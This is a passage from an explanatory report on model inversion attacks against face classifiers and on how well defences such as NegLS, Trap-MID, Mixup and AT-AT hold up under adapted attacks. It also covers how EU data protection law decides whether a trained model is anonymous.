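| Defence | Model accuracy | Standard PPA | Best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 82% | 97% |
| BiDO | 92% | 75% | 88% |
| NegLS | 91% | 11% | 69% |
| Trap-MID | 93% | 40% | 87% |
| Mixup | 97% | 49% | 91% |
| AT-AT | 94% | 6% | 6% |

Trap-MID defends a model by planting false targets for the attack to find. The model it protected leaked more under the adapted attacks than the undefended model did under standard PPA. NegLS resisted the adapted attacks better on CelebA, where success rose only from 34 to 36 percent, so testing a defence with a fixed attack is more misleading in some cases than in others.

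These results cast doubt on the protection that Zhang and colleagues reported for Mixup a month later, because their tests used PPA's original loss. The two teams must have tested different Mixup models, since standard PPA succeeded 11 percent of the time against one and 49 percent against the other. Someone still needs to run the adapted attacks on the model with the 11 percent rate.

AT-AT resisted inversion, but Smith and colleagues include it as an experimental tool, not a practical defence. It is designed to make the classifier rely on patterns that people can't see, which also makes the classifier extremely easy to fool. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, altering each pixel value by at most 0.00001 cut the accuracy of an AT-AT model from 92 to 30 percent.

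Smith and colleagues argue that AT-AT is an extreme case of a general trade-off between privacy and resistance to such tiny changes. A model that relies on visible features is harder to fool, but those features also help an attacker rebuild a recognisable face. They fitted a formula to undefended models and three defences, then used it to predict leakage from the other models, excluding AT-AT. The fit improved from 0.60 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect, when they used adapted attacks and a judge network trained to rely more on visible features. The relationship is fairly strong, but it comes from face classifiers and attacks that search through a generator, so it doesn't prove that every defence must make this trade-off.

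### Prior knowledge

A defender has much less control over what the attacker already knows. A company can't withdraw photographs of strangers from the internet or stop people from sharing a face generator, but it can avoid adding to the attacker's knowledge. The warfarin attack used published attribute frequencies and error rates, and Balle and colleagues' reconstruction of a missing record depended on knowing the model's random starting values. A hospital can publish fewer statistics and keep the starting values secret, but it still has to assume that employers, insurers and relatives know things about its patients.

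### Whether a trained model is anonymous under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. If a trained model is anonymous, its owner can store and share it without the GDPR's duties for personal data. *Algorithms that Remember* argued in 2018 that model inversion could make some models personal data.

The EU test for whether data is anonymous depends on the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must carry only an insignificant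 chance that someone could extract training data about a person from it, and only an insignificant chance that someone could obtain such data through queries.

The Board leaves the decision to national authorities, case by case, and lists factors for them to consider. The taxonomy turns these into more specific questions:

| Factor in the Board's opinion | Questions from the taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Who can access the model, and how | Do they get labels, scores, embeddings or parameters? How many queries can they send? |
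| What other information they could have | Do they know a victim's attributes, similar public data or part of the private data? |
| Cost and time | How much does preparation cost, and how much does each further victim cost? |
| Available technology | Did the tests include attacks adapted to the defence? |
| Resistance to attack | How well does the same attacker do without the model? |

The partial order can reduce the number of tests a model's owner has to run. If the tests use attacks close to the best possible, a model that is protected against a stronger attacker is also protected against weaker ones. The owner still has to test separately for attackers who can't be ranked against each other, such as a relative who knows one patient well and an insurer with partial records on thousands of patients.

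National authorities have approached the question differently. In July 2024, before the Board's opinion, Hamburg's authority argued that large language models don't store personal data. In guidance from July 2025, France's authority, the CNIL, asks developers to analyse and document whether their model is anonymous, which will often mean attacking it. The CNIL also accepts that a system built around a non-anonymous model may fall outside the GDPR if it reliably prevents users from extracting personal data. The taxonomy similarly distinguishes someone who gets only labels from a service from someone who has the parameters.

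In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data in which codes replace names may be personal for one holder but not for another who has no reasonable way to identify the people. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would add a similar rule to the definition of personal data. In February 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged legislators to reject that change. Even if the test depends on the holder, a company that publishes a model's parameters has to consider a very wide range of possible holders.

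Several questions remain matters of judgement, including which attackers count as reasonably likely. The Court has said that illegal methods, and those that take disproportionate effort, generally don't count, yet people do steal databases. Another question is how small a chance must be to count as insignificant. If the best attack recovers 1 percent of the people in a training set of 10,000, each person's risk may look small, but the attack still exposes 100 people.

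Regulators also have to decide which results amount to personal data about someone in the training set. Most of the warfarin attack's gain came from a general link between genes and doses, so its success is weak evidence that the model contains a particular patient's data. Conversely, the Board says that a model designed to provide personal data about the people it was trained on can't be anonymous. A face classifier that names the people in its training photographs arguably fits that description, even if nobody can reconstruct their faces.

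The answer can also change after release. An owner who relied on standard PPA would have estimated a success rate of 11 percent against the NegLS model, but the adapted attack raised it to 69 percent. A company that runs the model on its own servers can respond by restricting access, but one that has published the parameters can't take them back.
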